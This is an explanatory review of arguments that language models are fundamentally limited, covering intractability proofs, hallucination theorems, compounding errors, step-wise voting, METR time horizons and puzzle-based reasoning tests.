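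One can test the proof by substituting a task that networks already learn. Guerzhoy's example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. Let *s* be a photograph and *B*ₛ the labels that people would accept for it. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to label ImageNet photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done this well since 2012.

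The theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows, and photographs have a fixed size, so a simpler substitute that works at any size is a better test. Let *s* be a black-and-white image of *n* pixels, and let the behaviour be to say whether it has more white pixels than black ones. Counting pixels solves this at any size, and a learner that considers only pixel counts would find the rule from a few examples. By the proof's reasoning, learning it would still be intractable. The argument therefore cannot be right as it stands, whether or not human behaviour is tractable to learn.

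Van Rooij and colleagues attribute the apparent success of current AI to lenient tests, and say that rigorous ones reveal differences from human behaviour. Such differences are real, but the theorem's standard is much lower than human equivalence. Any program that beats chance by a modest margin meets it, and language models predict what people write next far better than chance.

Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion. They cite the 2024 theorem paper and again call AI systems decoys in an article on AI in psychology, listed in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*.

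### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-level AI unlearnable, not that it is learnable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which doesn't exist. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some kinds of solution. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same small filters all over an image, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A method with the right bias can learn quickly where a blind search would take impractically long, and no one has ruled out a suitable bias for learning human behaviour.

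A more promising repair would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps their behaviour includes examples as hard as those in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they wrote, learning may become much easier, as it did in the parity experiments of Wies and colleagues. If the data leave it out, the problem may be hard for an uninteresting reason. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but a system that fails to predict them could still match human intelligence.

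Guerzhoy's 2026 paper argues from evolution that if no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the view that such creatures are infeasible to produce by any means. It is a weaker reply to the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not work by studying samples of human behaviour.

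Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue on other grounds that human-level AI is impossible. They hold that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture, particularly in open-ended environments that are non-ergodic, which roughly means that a long record of the past does not reveal the future. But people also have no exact model of such environments and still act intelligently in them, so the lack of one does not by itself keep a machine below the human level. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that contaminated and badly built benchmarks exaggerate AI's progress.

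### The diagonal argument

The best-known proof that errors are unavoidable is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It uses diagonalisation, the technique with which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. List all the models in some class, list all possible inputs, and write each model's answers in a row. Then define the correct answer to each input as the opposite of what the model with the same number gives:

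| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Model 0 is wrong about input 0, model 1 about input 1, and so on down the list. More training does not help, because the list already contains every state that training could produce. If an answer can be any string of text, then for each input *i* there is a string that none of the models from 0 to *i* gives, and one can define that string as the correct answer. Each model is then wrong about infinitely many inputs, starting with the one that shares its number and including every later one.

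The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is a function built to disagree with the models. This function is similar to Contrary, the program used to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which the Sikkas used. The proof gives no reason to think that the dates of historical events or the side effects of drugs form such a function.

The guaranteed error can also fall on a very long input. Suppose the lists of models and inputs both run from shortest to longest. There are about 2^*L* strings of up to *L* bits, so an *L*-bit model is at around position 2^*L*, and the input at that position is also about *L* bits long. A model with 3 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 48 billion bits, so the first error this construction guarantees for it is on an input of roughly six gigabytes, thousands of times more text than fits in its context window. A different order could put one model's guaranteed error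 on a shorter input, but only by moving that model ahead of others in the list.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the broadest recent statement of the impossibility view, argues that LLMs have five limits, including hallucination. It uses the diagonal argument to show that errors occur on infinitely many inputs, and concludes that they are "pervasive rather than exceptional". That does not follow, because infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that is wrong only about inputs 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only seven errors in the first million inputs.

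The paper's proof also has a technical fault. It assumes a computer can list all computable models, and concludes that a function built to differ from every one of them is computable. But then some model on the list would compute that function, so the function would have to differ from itself. The argument does work for narrower classes, such as all programs that run in polynomial time, but then a slower program outside the class can compute the supposedly unlearnable function.

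*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every language model err on infinitely many inputs. It then argues that the probability of encountering one of those inputs can still be negligible. How often a model errs depends on which inputs people give it, and the diagonal argument does not account for that.

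Some versions of the argument that errors are unavoidable also count a refusal as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence the model writes is wrong, and writing nothing also fails the task. But no person could pass this test either, and a model that explains why the request is impossible has said nothing false.

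### Facts that appear only once

A different theorem, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), does estimate how often errors occur. It concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Suppose the training data contain eight statements about birthdays. Three give Marie Curie's, three give Albert Einstein's, and two each give the birthday of someone who appears nowhere else. How likely is the next statement from the same source to contain a fact that is not in the data?

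We can estimate this by removing one of the eight statements at random and checking whether its fact appears among the other seven. The fact will be missing only if it was one of the two that appear once, so the estimate is 2/8, or 25%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements. It is very rough with only eight statements, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of statements *n* grows. If 2,000 out of 10,000 statements contain a fact that appears once, about 20% of future statements will contain a new fact.

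The theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. For a language model, calibration means roughly that each group of statements to which it assigns equal probability appears in real text as often as the model predicts. If 20% of real birthday statements are absent from the training data, about 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates must also be new. The dates can't be inferred from the training data, so only about one in 365 of these new statements will be true. Nearly 20% of the birthday statements the model generates will therefore be false, even if every statement in its training data was correct.

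The result assumes that facts are rare among plausible statements and that the training data contain no hint about which unseen statements are true. The simple estimate above also assumes that unseen facts have similar probabilities of appearing. *Innovation* (2026) explains that without this last assumption, the bound weakens as the training data grow and eventually tells us nothing. For birthdays, with one true date in 365, this happens after a few hundred statements.

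Kalai and Vempala also note that there is no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about systematic facts, such as sums, because it can learn the rule. Facts that appear many times in the training data don't add to the estimate either. Their bound applies when a model generates text in the same proportions as its training data, so users will see fewer errors than the estimate suggests if they mostly ask about famous scientists, and more if they ask about obscure ones.

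A model does not have to be calibrated. If it only repeated statements from its training data, it would never make up a birthday. It would be badly calibrated, because it would never produce a new fact, but few users would mind.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects language models' false statements to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is true. A model that gave high probabilities to true statements and low probabilities to false ones could do this task by comparing each probability with a threshold. So if the training data don't contain enough information to distinguish true statements from false ones, a model trained to match those data will generate some false statements.

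This explains errors after the first stage of training, but later training could teach a model to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits it does not know.

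Whether a model should guess depends on how the test is scored. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, the expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of being right. This is positive only when *p* is above 75%, so below that level abstaining scores better. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate public rankings to stop penalising uncertainty, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

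The word "inevitable" also has a narrow meaning here, because a system can avoid false answers by abstaining. A program that looks up birthdays in a verified table and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a false one. It is less useful than a program that knows every birthday, and a model that always abstained would be useless. So the practical question is how many wrong answers a model gives for each useful one, which has to be measured.

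*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports error rates for ten open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The rates seem to count answers given where the model should have abstained. At the lowest setting of an adjustment the researchers tested, they ranged from about 13% for a Qwen model to 43% for a Gemma model. Raising the setting from 1 to 3 cut another Qwen model's rate from 38% to 15%, but lowered the Gemma model's only to 41%.

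## Do errors compound when a predictor acts over many steps?

An error rate that is acceptable for single answers can be too high for a task that needs many correct steps in a row. Yann LeCun argues that this applies to all autoregressive language models, which generate one token at a time.

### LeCun's formula

Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. LeCun presented this argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he wrote that training can make *e* smaller but that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". LeCun (2024) told a Harvard audience that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", and PPC Land reports that he said so again in New York in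 September 2025.

With an error rate *e* of 1% per step, the chance of success is 37% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. The chance of success falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *e*) steps, which is 69 steps for a 1% error rate and 693 for 0.1%, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows about ten times as many steps. The formula does not limit how low the error rate can go, so it does not set a maximum number of steps for all models.

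*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the mathematics but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. According to MCnad in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, LeCun acknowledged the second assumption by qualifying the claim with "assuming independence of errors".

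Error rates vary from token to token, since many tokens in an answer are easy to get right. If only ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer involve a real choice, and each has a 1% chance of error, the whole answer is right about 90% of the time.

Let *e*ᵢ be the chance that step *i* goes wrong when every earlier step was right. The chance of an error-free run is exactly the product of the terms (1 − *e*ᵢ), whether or not errors are independent. This product falls exponentially with the number of steps if the *e*ᵢ stay above some fixed positive level, but not if they shrink fast enough. For example, if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of an error-free run never falls below one half.

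The argument that errors compound depends most on the assumption that they are permanent. Suppose a model makes an error at 1% of steps, but has a 20% chance of correcting it at each later step. The share of time it spends on track then levels off at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the task is. A model can often make such corrections in a chain of thought, where it can write a wrong sum and then fix it, but it can't take back a payment it has already sent.

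The formula is also not specific to prediction, and would apply equally to a clerk who copies figures without ever checking them. Showing that predictors do worse than other systems requires a reason why their errors are especially frequent or hard to repair.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) gave one such reason in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns to predict records of the expert's choices and their results. It has no access to the prize's location, so it gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Given a record that the expert opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

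If the model instead picks box 1 itself, at random, it again predicts a prize with certainty because its records contain no wrong choices. The true chance is still 50%, because the model's own choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. A language model that guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers may similarly treat its guess as information about the menu.

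Feedback doesn't always correct the mistake. In a longer example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned from this expert tries machine 3 and loses. It began with a 20% belief that machine 3 was the best. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how well it predicted the loss:

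| | Machine 3 is best | Another machine is best | New belief in machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice is not evidence | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 8% |
| Choice counts as the expert's | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 33% |

After losing on a machine, the deluded model becomes more confident in that machine. It settled on a bad machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each. The corrected model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

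The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the calculation, this means leaving out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, which describe how the expert would have chosen. In training, the model acts first, and the expert then shows what they would have done at that point. The training penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the history continues with the model's action. The model therefore learns from histories in which its actions were not based on hidden knowledge.

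Recorded demonstrations alone can't generally provide this training. Once the model acts differently from the expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem. They also expected the effect to be negligible where observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as when a user pastes the menu into the prompt. Reinforcement learning can also avoid the problem, because the model takes its own actions and its training depends on the results.

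### Errors that lead to more errors

Trained language models show a related weakness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words with a number for each. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model in the first group tested, with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate of 1% per turn would have left 86% of runs error-free, so the models were getting worse as they went on.

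To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They then checked whether the model added correctly at turn 100, starting from whatever total the record showed. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Length was part of the problem for smaller models, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record. Even these larger models did worse when the record contained errors.

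Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a network trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a series of mistakes with more mistakes. This differs from self-delusion, which concerns hidden facts about the world, but in both cases one error makes the next more likely, so LeCun's formula is too optimistic about an ordinary predictor.

The effect largely disappeared in models trained to reason. With their reasoning mode on, which they had learned through reinforcement learning, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This could be because of the training itself or because these systems delete the reasoning from earlier turns, and the experiment did not separate the two. Deleting old turns also helped models without reasoning. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results,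 because the checks used up space in the context window and introduced new errors.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Large models that answered directly could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, could add 432. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Both models have since been overtaken.

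Adding numbers is much simpler than most work people give to agents. The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such tasks are correct.

### Voting at every step

A system can reduce errors without improving the model at all. Suppose it makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer. The step goes wrong only if at least two attempts do, which has probability

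3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is about 0.004%. Taking the majority answer from three independent attempts at each step cuts the error rate per step to about 0.03% and raises the chance of completing all 1,000 steps to about 74%. With five attempts per step, it is about 99%.

The votes have to take place during the task, because three attempts at the whole 1,000-step task would each have a 0.004% chance of being right, and a majority of them would almost never be right. Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers agree, which is easy for a number but harder for a paragraph.

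Most importantly, the attempts must not share mistakes. If a model gets a particular step wrong 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three attempts will be wrong 65% of the time, and more votes will raise the error rate further. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the running total helped a 12-billion-parameter model only slightly, and much less than spending a similar number of tokens on written reasoning.

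### A million moves without an error

Voting worked far better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle on which Apple's researchers had reported that reasoning models collapse. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, by moving one disk at a time and never placing a disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks needs at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575.

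The system, called MAKER, makes a fresh call to the model for every move. Each call receives the instructions, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026), which tests a similar method, notes that discarding the history stops errors from accumulating through the context. A wrong position would still pass to the next call, so MAKER takes a vote before it accepts a position.

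Voting continues until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability *p* and all the wrong attempts agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). Applied to all 1,048,575 moves, this gives the following chances of a perfect solution:

| Lead required | 1% error per attempt | 0.1% error per attempt |
|---|---|---|
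| 1 vote | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The vote lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A task a thousand times longer therefore takes a thousand times as much computation for the extra steps, plus a modest amount for extra votes. Asking for several moves per call would take much more computation, because long answers rarely match exactly. The expected amount grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

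Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and required a lead of three votes. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs of confusion. About 1 in 1,000 answers of ordinary length were wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 of those longer than about 700 tokens.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly and needed more than three million calls to the model. In *Cracking the Million-Step Problem with Multi-Agent AI System*, kenhuangus gives an estimated cost of $3,500 but names a different model, so the figure is only a rough guide. Cognizant (2025), whose laboratory ran the experiment, reports that small models gave the best reliability for the money.

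This is direct evidence that a system can avoid the exponential decline even when its component keeps making errors. But the prompt included the method. The model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved that disk, and otherwise make the only legal move that left it in place. A short program could have produced the same million moves. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether the system could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one.

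Even with such simple steps, errors were not fully independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were unusually difficult for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When badly formatted answers were treated more leniently, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Voting would have failed if the model usually gave the same wrong answer on even one step.

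In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to find its own way to split a multiplication problem into parts. Some calls to the model generated possible splits, and others voted on the splits and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This suggests that voting can also help with choosing steps, but only in a domain where good ways to divide a problem are well known.

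### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Real tasks rarely consist of equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The agent's success rate then has a half-life. If the agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. Ord suggested that long tasks have many parts that must all go right, and that agents are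 poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this model, the task length for 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the length for 50% success. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

Later figures fit much less well. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR's curve put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. The ratio is 0.09, when a constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets the steepness. These two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.58, which gives the following predictions:

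| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Compared with an agent that fails at a constant rate, Opus 4.5 seems less reliable on short tasks but more reliable on very long ones. That is a problem for anyone who needs 99% reliability, but it does not look like an exponential collapse. The figures in the table are approximate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are not separate measurements. The 50% horizon is also uncertain, ranging from just under 2 hours to over 20, according to Aigazine.

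People's results decline even more slowly. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, success at 12 hours would be about 0.4%, since 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of every hour and a half.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes, although Ord notes that mixing people of different ability would also make the decline more gradual.

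Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on, as quoted in Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. But Zhao shows that curves like METR's can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 16 hours. Average success is then 73% on one-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that fitted the one-hour figure would predict only 8% on eight-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task, because the longer tasks that agents complete are mostly of the easier kind.

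Running the same task more than once can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. In METR's first data release, the five leading models did better than this on repeated attempts. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task rather than falls. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human working time may also be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can distinguish between these explanations.

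Zhao also cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated attempts at the same task. In 83% of the sets, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Many failures are therefore systematic rather than random. An agent that lacks the knowledge or method for a task tends to fail it every time, so a vote among several attempts will not help.

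Time horizons have grown very quickly. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about 16 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had changed its set of tasks in between. If each model failed at a constant rate during a task, that rate would have fallen by a factor of about 16 between the two models, in little more than a year.

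METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few tasks in the new set (METR, 2026). In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated". When an agent fails so few tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR would need longer tasks to find the length at which the newest agents' success rates fall to one half.

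## What do puzzles of rising difficulty show?

METR's tasks differ from one another in many ways besides length. A puzzle that comes in several sizes allows a more controlled test, because its rules stay the same as it grows. Several research groups have given such puzzles to language models and found sizes beyond which the models almost always fail. Some of these researchers conclude that the models have reached a basic limit on reasoning.

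### Multiplication and Einstein's riddle

*Faith and Fate* (2023), an influential early study by Nouha Dziri and her colleagues, tested GPT-4 on multiplication and on versions of Einstein's riddle. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 at first multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Einstein's riddle describes a row of houses and gives clues, such as that the Englishman lives in the red house. The solver has to work out each house's colour and its owner's nationality, pet and so on. GPT-4 always solved puzzles with two houses and two attributes, but it solved only 10% of those with four of each and none with five of each.

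The number of possible answers grows very quickly as the puzzles get larger. Two houses with two attributes allow only four arrangements. Five colours can go with five houses in 120 ways, so five houses with five attributes allow 120⁵, or about 25 billion, arrangements.

To find out whether more training would help, the team trained an older model, GPT-3, on 1.8 million multiplication examples. It then did well on new problems that resembled its training data, which included products of two three-digit numbers and of a two-digit and a four-digit number. But it was right only 2% of the time on products of a four-digit and a three-digit number. Most of these products have seven digits, one more than the longest products of the familiar kinds.

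This is good evidence that GPT-3 had not learned a general method of multiplication. It does not show that transformers can't learn one. Multiplication is in TC0, and Amiri and colleagues' small transformers learned it with a chain of thought.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group ran similar tests of planning. In 2022 they published a benchmark called *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Two years later they tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and it did significantly better than earlier models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple note this improvement in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and they wanted to know how much of the earlier weakness remained.

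### Apple's four puzzles

"The Illusion of Thinking" uses puzzles because questions from mathematics benchmarks may appear in training data. People did better on the 2025 round of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 round, which suggests that the 2025 round was easier, but the models did worse on it. One possible reason is that the 2024 questions were already on the internet when the models were trained.

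| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, *N* disks | Move a stack to another peg, never placing a disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue | Swap the two colours along a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents | Take everyone across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
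| Blocks World, *N* blocks | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one top block at a time | Depends on the arrangement |

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and used a simulator to check every move. The models had no tools.

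On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as those with it, or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. There, it typically made only about four valid moves before an invalid one.

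Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Most answers were still far below the token limit, so the researchers inferred a basic limit on how well reasoning scales with difficulty. But a model that lacked computation would probably use all the tokens it had. Writing less on a harder puzzle looks more like a habit learned in training, although the experiment did not test this.

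Giving the models the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. On both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The main difficulty therefore seems to have been carrying out the method rather than discovering it.

### Which criticisms held up?

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. One objection was that the longer answers would not fit within the token limit. To move the largest disk in the Tower of Hanoi, the player must first move all the others out of the way and then move them back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, 12 need 4,095 and 13 need 8,191. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, over the limit of 64,000.

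Apple's researchers removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from a later version of their paper. But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens. In an early draft of the reply, Lawsen assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have put the token limit at six or seven disks. After commenters pointed out that models don't do this, he corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit.

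He argued instead that models stop early to keep their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early probably explains some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list, but not a wrong move within it.

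Lawsen was right that the original River Crossing tests included puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and that every answer to them was marked as a failure. The revised paper leaves these puzzles out. The main River Crossing result did not depend on them, because most models already failed with three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Apple's researchers replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence that a model can reason through the steps. They compared this to a student using software in an integration exam. Their objection is reasonable if the question is what the model can do alone,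 but Lawsen's result means that the 15-disk puzzle is easy for a system that can run programs.

Other critics suspected that the failures came from the randomness with which models normally select tokens. Apple's researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always selected the most probable token, and it collapsed sooner. With eight disks it solved none of the puzzles, compared with 18% before, and in Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks instead of 30. So random selection did not cause the failures. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so this test does not rule out an accumulation of mistakes. The Blocks World result also shows that the puzzle size at which a model collapses can depend heavily on a setting unrelated to the puzzle.

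### Long puzzles and hard puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves to solve, but a simple rule like the one in Meyerson and colleagues' prompt always gives the next move. Blocks World can be much harder even when the solution is short. Simple methods quickly find a solution close to the shortest, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. Lawsen points out that Apple's prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. The models may have used tokens on a harder problem than the simulator required.

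In a long puzzle, even a small and constant error rate looks like a collapse. LeCun's formula, with moves in place of tokens, gives these chances of solving the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Solved with 1% errors | Solved with 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

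If a model has a 1% chance of making an error on each move of the Tower of Hanoi, its chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, even though it is no worse at the last move than at the first. If the error rate is ten times lower, the same drop happens with just over three more disks.

Apple's results do not exactly fit a constant error rate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 40 in every puzzle, it would fail the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, roughly half the time, but it solved that puzzle nearly every time. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Mistakes therefore seem to depend on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves already made. The shorter reasoning on large puzzles could be one cause.

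### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the approach to nine kinds of puzzle. The researchers tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and a Qwen model, all without tools, at five or six levels of difficulty. A program accepted only completely valid answers. Average success fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels. The researchers attribute the failures to fundamental limitations in tracking a changing situation, applying many constraints together and planning ahead.

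The models differed greatly, however. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, while nearly half of Kimi K2's answers were incomplete or unreadable. GPT-5 Pro's results did not follow the theoretical difficulty of the problems. It solved all six levels of Boolean satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level four. This is possible because small cases of an NP-complete problem can be easy, and a model can still make a mistake in a long sequence of easy moves.

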